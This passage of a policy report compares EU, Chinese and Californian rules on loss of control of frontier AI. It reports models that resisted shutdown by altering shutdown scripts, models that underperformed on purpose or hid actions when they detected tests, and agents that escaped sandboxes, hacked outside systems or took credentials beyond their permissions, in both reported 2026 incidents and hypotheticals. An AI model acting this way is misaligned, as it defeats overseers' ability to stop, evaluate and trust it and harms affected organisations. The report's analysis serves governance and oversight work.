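The company also chooses its safety margin, which allows for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that may fail. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Heron's result of 30 percent is below the 50 percent at which tier 3 begins. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the company would treat the result as 40 percent and could release Heron, but a margin of 25 points would raise it to 55 percent and prevent the release.

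The code does not require companies to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version with its main justification. The company therefore decides first what is acceptable, but its decision does not bind the Commission, which can restrict the model if necessary.

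### How the drafts changed

The first draft of the code, published in November 2024, listed loss of control and the automation of AI research as two separate systemic risks. The other four were cyber offence, CBRN risks, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

The main list had its present form by the third draft, in March 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based mainly on that draft, and the framework lists the same four risks as the final code. The final text still includes automated AI research as one of the sources of loss of control, so a company cannot treat a model that builds other models as a purely commercial matter. Discrimination now appears only among the examples that companies consult when they search for further risks.

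The code also became shorter. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, while the final version has ten. Some of the reduction came from rearranging the text. For instance, outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment, but an appendix still requires it. The omission of key performance indicators matters more for loss of control, because outsiders could have used these fixed measures to compare companies' performance.

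### Who signed the code

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the commitments on loss of control. It objected to the rest of the code, especially its rules on copyright.

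### The Commission's first requests

When its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from independent experts until it had those powers.

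Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first difficult cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies informed the Commission before they told the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

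The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, so the number of companies contacted is a poor measure of how many were asked about loss of control. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

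On 9 October, the European Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise it on the Act, to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". The agenda also included AI that improves itself and how well people can still monitor models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

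Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions that the Commission sent in November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November, the Commission was not publicly known to have taken any measures against the two companies beyond such questions.

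The Commission may not have full authority over these incidents. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its authority. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory and into another company's systems does not clearly fit either category, because it causes real harm in a test that its developer meant to keep isolated.

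The Commission's case is stronger if the model, or another version of it, was already on the market. Recital 110 also supports broad supervision because, under it, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. Signatories to the voluntary code have accepted duties during development too, but such a code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest when a developer knows least about what its new model can do.

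### Standards for human oversight

European standards do little to settle these questions because they mainly support the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems, override their results, and interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware that they may trust it too much.

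The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems could help in a pension office, if its software counts as high-risk. They require that a person be able to question a result and stop the system. On loss of control, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mainly covers what a model might do by itself. But a stop button on one product does not show that a developer could recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

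JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, has been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, opposed delaying the AI Act and insisted that the standards be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, but the EU later postponed the high-risk rules.

MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that the leading AI companies want industry to lead the writing of safety standards for frontier models. Their engineers know the models best, but such standards would give the companies still more influence over the tests they have to pass.

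### Companies that grade themselves

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

The company in Lyon, for example, counts its own training operations, sets its own risk tiers and safety margin, and selects the outside evaluators. If it cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, it may proceed without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty. It also has a commercial reason to find the risk acceptable, especially if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

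The drafters' July 2025 statement does not answer this criticism directly, but it mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The chapter suggests a reason for leaving thresholds to companies, since it describes finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge". A fixed test for self-copying might be out of date within a year, and developers could train their models to pass it. That is a good argument against writing one test into the code permanently, but a weaker one against common minimum thresholds that the Commission could revise regularly. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years.

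They mainly called for a stronger regulator, with 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people in all to implement the Act. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that the safety unit had just over 40 people, in an office of more than 140. A unit of that size might examine a handful of developers closely, but not hundreds of models.

The Commission has followed another of the drafters' recommendations and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which an employee in Lyon could use to report that the company had hidden a bad test result. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office could use these to repeat the company's tests and check whether Heron really succeeds in only 30 percent of its attempts.

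## China's rules, from a future scenario to AI agents

The EU's code of practice defines loss of control in one way, but Chinese officials use the term in two senses. The first is a future scenario in which an AI system gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. The second, which a 2026 government policy calls "operational loss of control", happens when an AI agent of the kind companies already use exceeds its instructions or permissions, and somebody has to stop it and repair the damage. The Chinese word for losing control, *shikong*, suits both senses because people also use it for a car that skids off the road.

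Chinese authorities have dealt with the future scenario mainly in guidance, while they are preparing a mandatory standard on the safety of agents.

| Document | Date | Status | Sense of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Voluntary, replaced by 2.0 | Future scenario |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Voluntary, replaced by 3.0 | Future scenario, with a principle of preventing it |
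| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary, current | Both |
| Implementing opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy without penalties of its own | Operational |
| National standard on agent safety | In preparation | Proposed; binding once issued | Operational |

### The scenario in versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, described it as China's first such framework and noted its substantial treatment of frontier risks.

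In this version, TC260 did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later, in version 2.0, the committee added that the AI may first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

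The leap matters because it leaves people less time to react. If abilities grow gradually, a developer that catches a model copying itself in a test can improve its safeguards before a more capable model arrives. After a leap, the first model to show the ability may already be good at using it. TC260 updates its framework once a year, which suits gradual progress much better than a sudden leap.

The EU code also lists two steps in the scenario, self-replication and power-seeking, as sources of loss of control, so a European company has to consider them. The list does not include self-awareness. Its closest item is self-reasoning, which a developer can look for by checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Researchers have no agreed test for self-awareness, and the danger does not depend on it, because a model that has copied itself to a thousand servers is equally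 hard to stop whether or not it is aware of anything.

Version 2.0 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation that the regulator later published on its website, this meant loss of control that threatens human survival and development. The interpretation also referred to "AI breaking loose". In 2025, the principle was therefore about catastrophe and had little to do with smaller failures, such as an office agent deleting the wrong files.

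SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 introduced a five-level grading system for everyday risks. An AI system's level depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. An agent that adjusts valves at a gas plant would rank high because of where it works, and one that a phone maker installs on 100 million phones would rank high because of its scale. An agent that books appointments for a dental clinic would probably rank low, even if it ran on the same model as the other two.

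At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Jeff Wu, a research engineer at Anthropic, used driving to illustrate why scale matters. Human drivers are dangerous, he said, but they never all steer into pedestrians at the same moment. If cars run on advanced AI, one software update could cause large-scale failures almost at once (HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026)).

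The three factors work less well for a model still in the laboratory. It has few users and no application yet, so only its intelligence can raise its grade. But the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test, before anyone had put it to use. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is crude, but a developer can apply it before a model has customers.

Under version 2.0, people keep the final decision, and circuit breakers shut a system off when it crosses a set limit. At the gas plant, an engineer might have to approve each pressure change the agent proposes. If the pressure still rose too high, a circuit breaker would cut the agent's access to the valves. These are sensible protections against an accident at the plant, but they would do little in TC260's own scenario, where the AI copies itself to computers elsewhere and has a reason to stay below the limit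 until it has done so.

Version 2.0 is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat it as a roadmap for later standards. They see growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. TC260's earlier requirements for generative AI eventually became a national standard. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration keeps its influence over AI policy through these yearly updates.

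### What version 3.0 changed

TC260 released the current version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the organisations that helped draft it include two linked to the regulator, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's own data and technology centre.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes loss of control partly as a present development. In the preface, the committee says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. It urges vigilance about whether the technology will develop faster, or in another direction, than people can foresee and control. In 2025, the committee had described a leap in intelligence only as a possibility.

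The chapter on risks is more concrete. Among the faults of AI models, next to made-up answers, TC260 lists behaviour that departs from what people expect. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 adds a box with cases from industry reports:

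- Some models that received a shutdown command refused to stop, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue their task.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Some models exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems.

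TC260 doesn't name a company, but the last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. The middle case is also a problem for TC260's own grading system, because if a model hides its abilities during a test, the company will underestimate its intelligence and may put it at too low a level.

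The same chapter distinguishes misuse from loss of control in cyberattacks. An attacker who types a request in plain language and receives a working attack has misused the model. TC260 separately lists the case of an agent that oversteps the rules during a legitimate task and carries out an attack nobody asked for.

Version 3.0 also separates the risks of agents from those of robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed this change in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said version 1.0 concentrated on flaws in AI and risks from its use, and version 2.0 went further into effects on jobs and ethics. Since late 2025, AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so actions in a computer network can now have consequences in the physical world.

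The principle on loss of control has changed accordingly and now names agents whose behaviour goes out of control as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 still mentions the future scenario of AI escaping human control in its introduction to the chapter on risks, as the most extreme of the "derivative" risks, which arise from AI's effects on society.

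TC260 connects loss of control to catastrophic risk in two places. It calls for research into shared international norms for catastrophic risks from AI, and for prompt measures against dangers to human survival and development. Neither passage gives a number of deaths or amount of damage, so a company can't use them to calculate whether a risk is catastrophic.

The appendix on agents is more useful to engineers. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares its approach to how a company manages its staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and removes any processes still running. This last step is easy to neglect, so an agent may still have a working password months after the company stopped using it.

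Version 3.0 remains voluntary, but according to Wen, regulators can use it as a benchmark when they examine a company, and following it may help a company win users' trust. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine some of them.

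Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, told the same broadcaster that the system still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Regulators could examine only a fraction of them closely, so the value of testing would depend heavily on how well they chose which models to test.

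### The 2026 policy on AI agents

In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents that identifies operational loss of control as a security risk. HK01 gives examples from early 2026, when agents changed system permissions in the middle of the night, secretly used company servers to mine cryptocurrency, and emptied the mailbox of a person in charge of safety.

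According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Suppose a freight company in Ningbo has an agent that books space on container ships. One night, the agent finds a manager's password, uses it to get a cheaper rate, and starts cancelling bookings that the company has already promised to customers. The four abilities might then work as follows:

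- Detect: a monitoring program notices that the agent is using a password that belongs to a person.
- Intervene: an employee on the night shift receives an alert and pauses the agent.
- Block: the booking system rejects any further cancellations from the agent, and the company changes the password.
- Recover: the company restores the cancelled bookings from its records and buys space on another ship where the original places have gone.

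This policy goes beyond a simple stop button because it includes recovery. Pausing the agent prevents new cancellations, but the customers' containers still have no place on the ship. Timing also matters, because if the monitoring program raises the alarm only the next morning, other companies may have taken all the places.

The policy also calls for protection against data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. An outsider might have planted the instruction to cancel bookings on a web page that the agent read. The freight company would have the same cancelled bookings to deal with whether the agent had failed or been attacked, so it makes sense for one policy to cover both.

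Users should know about the decisions an agent makes autonomously and keep the final say. This is hard because people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves. If the freight company's staff had to confirm 2,000 bookings a day, they would soon click "yes" without reading. The company might instead let the agent choose among approved carriers, require permission for any booking above 50,000 yuan, and leave contracts with new carriers to its staff. It would then have to prevent the agent from splitting one large booking into several small ones.

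Most of these incidents would count only as "deviation" on Apollo Research's scale, and would not meet the 2026 international report's definition of loss of control. But they are frequent enough for companies to learn from them. Nobody can rehearse the whole future scenario, but a freight company can test some of its safeguards by practising how to stop its agent and restore its bookings.

### Why the policy cannot impose fines by itself

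English-language press reports call the policy "rules" that "require" developers to do things. Its Chinese title, as given by HK01, translates roughly as "Implementing Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents". In China, an "opinion" is a policy document that sets out what the government wants from officials and companies. It cannot create administrative penalties, because Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal government rules to do so. The wording reported in English would also be hard to enforce, because a developer could claim to have "improved" its ability to detect bad behaviour after a very small change.

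People who say the policy became enforceable on 15 July 2026 are probably confusing it with China's separate rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. Those rules took effect on that date, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

An opinion can still be very influential. The State Council, China's cabinet, used the same form in August 2025 for its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI throughout the economy. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by a research institute under the industry ministry, starts from that policy and discusses how to build safety into the growth it is expected to produce. The opinions on agents cover both industrial applications and safety, so officials who want to please the ministries have reasons to encourage agents and to limit them.

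The government could enforce some of the same duties through other laws. For example, the data protection law would apply if the freight company's agent leaked customers' personal data. Fewer binding rules address AI itself. According to AI Safety in China, the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law emphasized AI's importance but created no new binding obligations for AI developers. TC260's emergency response guidelines, from autumn 2025, are also voluntary.

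A mandatory national standard would change this. Outlook India reports that China has begun drafting one on the safety of AI agents, and that Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, considers it the first of its kind in the world. An agent that failed the standard could not legally be offered in China, whether a Chinese or a foreign company had built it.

The drafters will have to turn general duties into requirements that a laboratory can check. "Able to intervene" might become a maximum number of seconds between a stop command and the agent's last action. The appendix to version 3.0 is an obvious source. China also already has a guidance document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, according to OhmyNews. But the drafters may weaken the requirements, as TC260 did with those for generative AI.

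The standard's scope will matter as much as its strictness. A rule for products on the market would cover the freight company's agent, but it might not cover a model that a developer is still testing on its own computers. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act creates the same problem. If the Chinese standard doesn't solve it, the most capable models will be exempt when their developers understand them least.

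### How seriously officials take the risk

Xi Jinping backed the concern in July 2026, when he attended the conference in Shanghai for the first time. According to The Straits Times, he said that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks. TC260 uses the same two terms to classify risks.

On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems outside. Two weeks later, version 3.0 included such a case. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

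In the same week, state security minister Chen Yixin published an article listing six risks of AI. Loss of control is not among them, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The first is to political security, from deepfakes and rumours that hostile forces might spread. It is followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies over AI technology, strain on the way society is governed, and changes in warfare. A security minister's job is to focus on spies and enemies more than software faults, so his list is weak evidence of the rest of the government's priorities. It does suggest that loss of control is not yet a subject every senior official has to mention.

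Even TC260 gives loss of control limited space, and a company following its whole framework has dozens of other things to attend to. OhmyNews points out that Version 3.0 also covers threats to national ideology, damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. TC260 also counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

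A company will probably start with the rules that can keep its product off the market, and many of these concern content. CSET found that political concerns shaped China's generative AI standards. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Chinese experts and companies still concentrate on immediate matters such as US chip restrictions, filing models with the authorities, content compliance and copyright in training data. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's monitoring in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is consistent with these incentives, but Concordia monitors models from several countries, so Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation.

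According to AI Safety in China, a major think tank affiliated with the Chinese state acknowledges in a report the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The think tank gives this risk a medium-to-low priority because it considers loss of control unlikely in the near term.

This argument has two weaknesses. A low probability justifies a low priority only if the damage is limited or there will be time to prepare later, and version 2.0 warned of a leap that would leave little time. The report also came out before the incidents of summer 2026, which did not involve general intelligence of that kind but did show that models sometimes break out of tests without being asked. Still, the ranking is not simply complacent, because the same think tank tested coding models for a danger that already existed and found that most had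 inadequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the two senses of the term. The think tank ranked the loss of control over future general intelligence, while Wang was talking about models that exist now. A government can consistently treat the first risk as remote and the second as urgent. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese policymakers see AI as a powerful but governable technology whose risks they can contain through standards, regulation and state supervision. Anthropic has suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this. Tse thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

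Foreign sceptics doubt Beijing's sincerity for other reasons. Hart, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), says China used earlier talks with Washington mainly to gather information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China has little willingness to make and keep international commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. These judgements concern diplomacy, and a government can negotiate in bad faith abroad while still wanting its own freight companies to be able to stop their agents.

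Chinese state media have used the term as an argument in that rivalry. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, the Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China from AI innovation would itself increase the risk of loss of control worldwide. Because of such editorials, how often Chinese sources mention loss of control is poor evidence of how concerned they are about it.

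Drafting a mandatory standard is better evidence that the government takes operational loss of control seriously, because the standard will impose costs on Chinese companies. The evidence that it takes the future scenario seriously is much weaker. Officials have written the scenario into three frameworks, but so far they have mostly called for vigilance and research. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that AI safety as a whole has "risen much higher on the agenda" in China, but that the government has not made up its mind about it.

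### Open-weight models

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which makes the promise of permanent human control difficult to keep. A circuit breaker works only if the person running the model leaves it in place. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares several countries' policies, explains that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards by training it further.

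TC260 acknowledges this in version 3.0, where it criticises both open-source and closed models. People may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of an open-source model, and the developer cannot repair every copy when it discovers a flaw. With a closed model, the company alone decides on the safeguards. The company's rules may be obscure, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. Both criticisms are fair, but the flaws of closed models are easier to correct, because a government can order a company to let auditors examine its model but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

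Open weights proved useful after the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times, the platform analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had been less helpful. Their risk became clearer in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Professional testers had built that sandbox to contain the model, but a student who downloads it may run it without any sandbox.

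Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the release of the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials were willing to tolerate the risk. The releases alone do not show whether officials studied the models and found the risk acceptable or did not examine loss of control very closely.

The benefits to China are easier to identify. Developers around the world now build on Chinese models, and some may think better of the country as a result. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* adds that open weights help China expand its domestic chip industry and bring its technical standards to developing countries. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* lists government support among the conditions in which these models have developed. If Beijing imposed a ban, it would therefore give up commercial and diplomatic gains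 it already has in order to prevent a harm it has so far described mostly as a possibility.

The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", which would treat models differently according to their risk. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that Z.AI had released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. A month later, it concluded that China's new export controls on AI would not end open-weight releases.

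A tiered system would have to grade models differently from how TC260 does now. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can measure the model's intelligence, but it cannot know TC260's other two factors, where people will use the model and how many will use it. The same model may book dental appointments at a clinic and control gas valves at a plant. The authorities would learn this only after the weights are public, when it is too late to withhold them, so a decision to restrict a model would have to rest mainly on pre-release tests.

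## Catastrophic risk in United States law

Unlike the EU's code and China's frameworks, California's SB 53, the first American statute on the safety of frontier models, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under this law, a model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if its escape could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale.

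New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost word for word. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the federal government relies on voluntary guidance, tests and an agreement with six companies. The states therefore set the binding rules, and the White House and some members of Congress have spent the past year trying to stop them.

### The definition in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

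AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will, in the statute's words, "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Damage to property, or its loss, counts equally if it exceeds $1 billion. The work may be development, storage, use or deployment. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

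- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The weapons item describes misuse, and the last item describes loss of control. The middle item can describe either. A thief might leave an agent to empty bank accounts overnight, or an agent might empty them without being told to, in order to meet a sales target set by its owner.

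The word "or" makes the last item fairly broad. If a customer can no longer control a model but the developer still can, the model has evaded its user, which is enough under SB 53 but not under the international report's definition. SB 53 still requires the model to evade someone, so it doesn't cover the pension office that can no longer work without its AI systems, even though that office has lost control in some researchers' sense.

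SB 53 also uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. The legislature's findings list it with hacking and biological attacks as a source of catastrophic risk, and the rules on reporting incidents use it too.

The statute excludes several kinds of harm, including harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in the value of shares. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident may exclude more. Suppose a model copies itself into the computers of 3,000 small firms and costs each of them $500,000. The total of $1.5 billion exceeds the threshold if a court treats the spread as one incident, but each loss falls far below it if the court treats every break-in separately. The statute doesn't explain how to separate one incident from the next, which is hardest to do when a model can replicate.

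### Which developers it covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This threshold is ten times the EU's, so 10,000 chips that would pass the EU's in 29 days would need about 290 days to pass California's.

The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $200 million in revenue could train an equally capable model without publishing a safety framework. It would still have to publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It also could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

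The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it may then need to pass another law. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This required review does not include the law's figures for casualties and damage.

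### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and its use of outside assessors. The subject closest to loss of control is the risk from the developer's internal use of its own models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

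Internal use matters because a company may use its most capable model to write code for months before releasing it to customers. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers that period. SB 53 expressly covers it, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes development and storage. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, which the public does not see, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

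California's SB 53 leaves more to the company's discretion than the EU's code does. Signatories to the code must define tiers of risk for loss of control and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach, but does not forbid the release of a model the company considers dangerous. If the company's own framework forbids the release, however, releasing the model breaks the law.

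A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report a danger or a violation, but somebody inside the company must still notice the problem and be willing to report it. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the legislature dropped the requirement.

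### Two escapes

A good first test is the model from the earlier comparison that copied itself to an outside server, ran there for two days and damaged nothing before staff shut the server down. Suppose a large developer in San Diego built it.

In the second case, a distributor of food and medicines uses an agent built on a frontier model to run its cold stores. The agent switches off the refrigeration to save electricity and locks out the staff who try to stop it. Stock worth $900 million spoils, but nobody is injured.

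Neither event reaches the thresholds in SB 53. The distributor's loss is at least $100 million short, even if the developer's shares fall by $3 billion the next morning. But the definition concerns foreseeable risk, so damage below the thresholds does not rule out a catastrophic risk.

Whether the San Diego model's escape carried a catastrophic risk under the law depends on what else the model could do. If tests had shown that it could shut down a power grid without help, keeping it on a poorly secured machine may have carried such a risk, even though no harm resulted. If the model was a poor hacker and could do little else that was dangerous, the same escape carried no catastrophic risk, although the company lost control of it just as fully.

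The same question arises with the cold stores. If the agent could also reach warehouses holding another $2 billion of stock, and an electrician happened to cut the power to its server in time, a loss above $1 billion was foreseeable. If the agent could reach only $900 million of stock, a loss that large was probably not foreseeable.

The developer's duties to assess and disclose apply even before this analysis is done. Its framework must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

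SB 53 also requires the developer to keep the promises in its framework. If the San Diego company's framework commits it to suspend tests of any model that copies itself, and managers let the tests continue, the company has broken the law even if no damage results. A vaguer framework would have allowed the tests to continue. SB 53 can therefore apply to an escape that causes no harm, but how far it does so depends largely on what the developer chose to promise. Whether the company must report either event to the state depends on separate rules.

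### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed California by replacing the text of its RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in 2025. The amending bill, as introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including a model that evades control, and its thresholds for computation and revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the new text as effective from 1 January 2027.

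Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive law built on the same template.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Binding | Enacted, binding from 1 January 2027 | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
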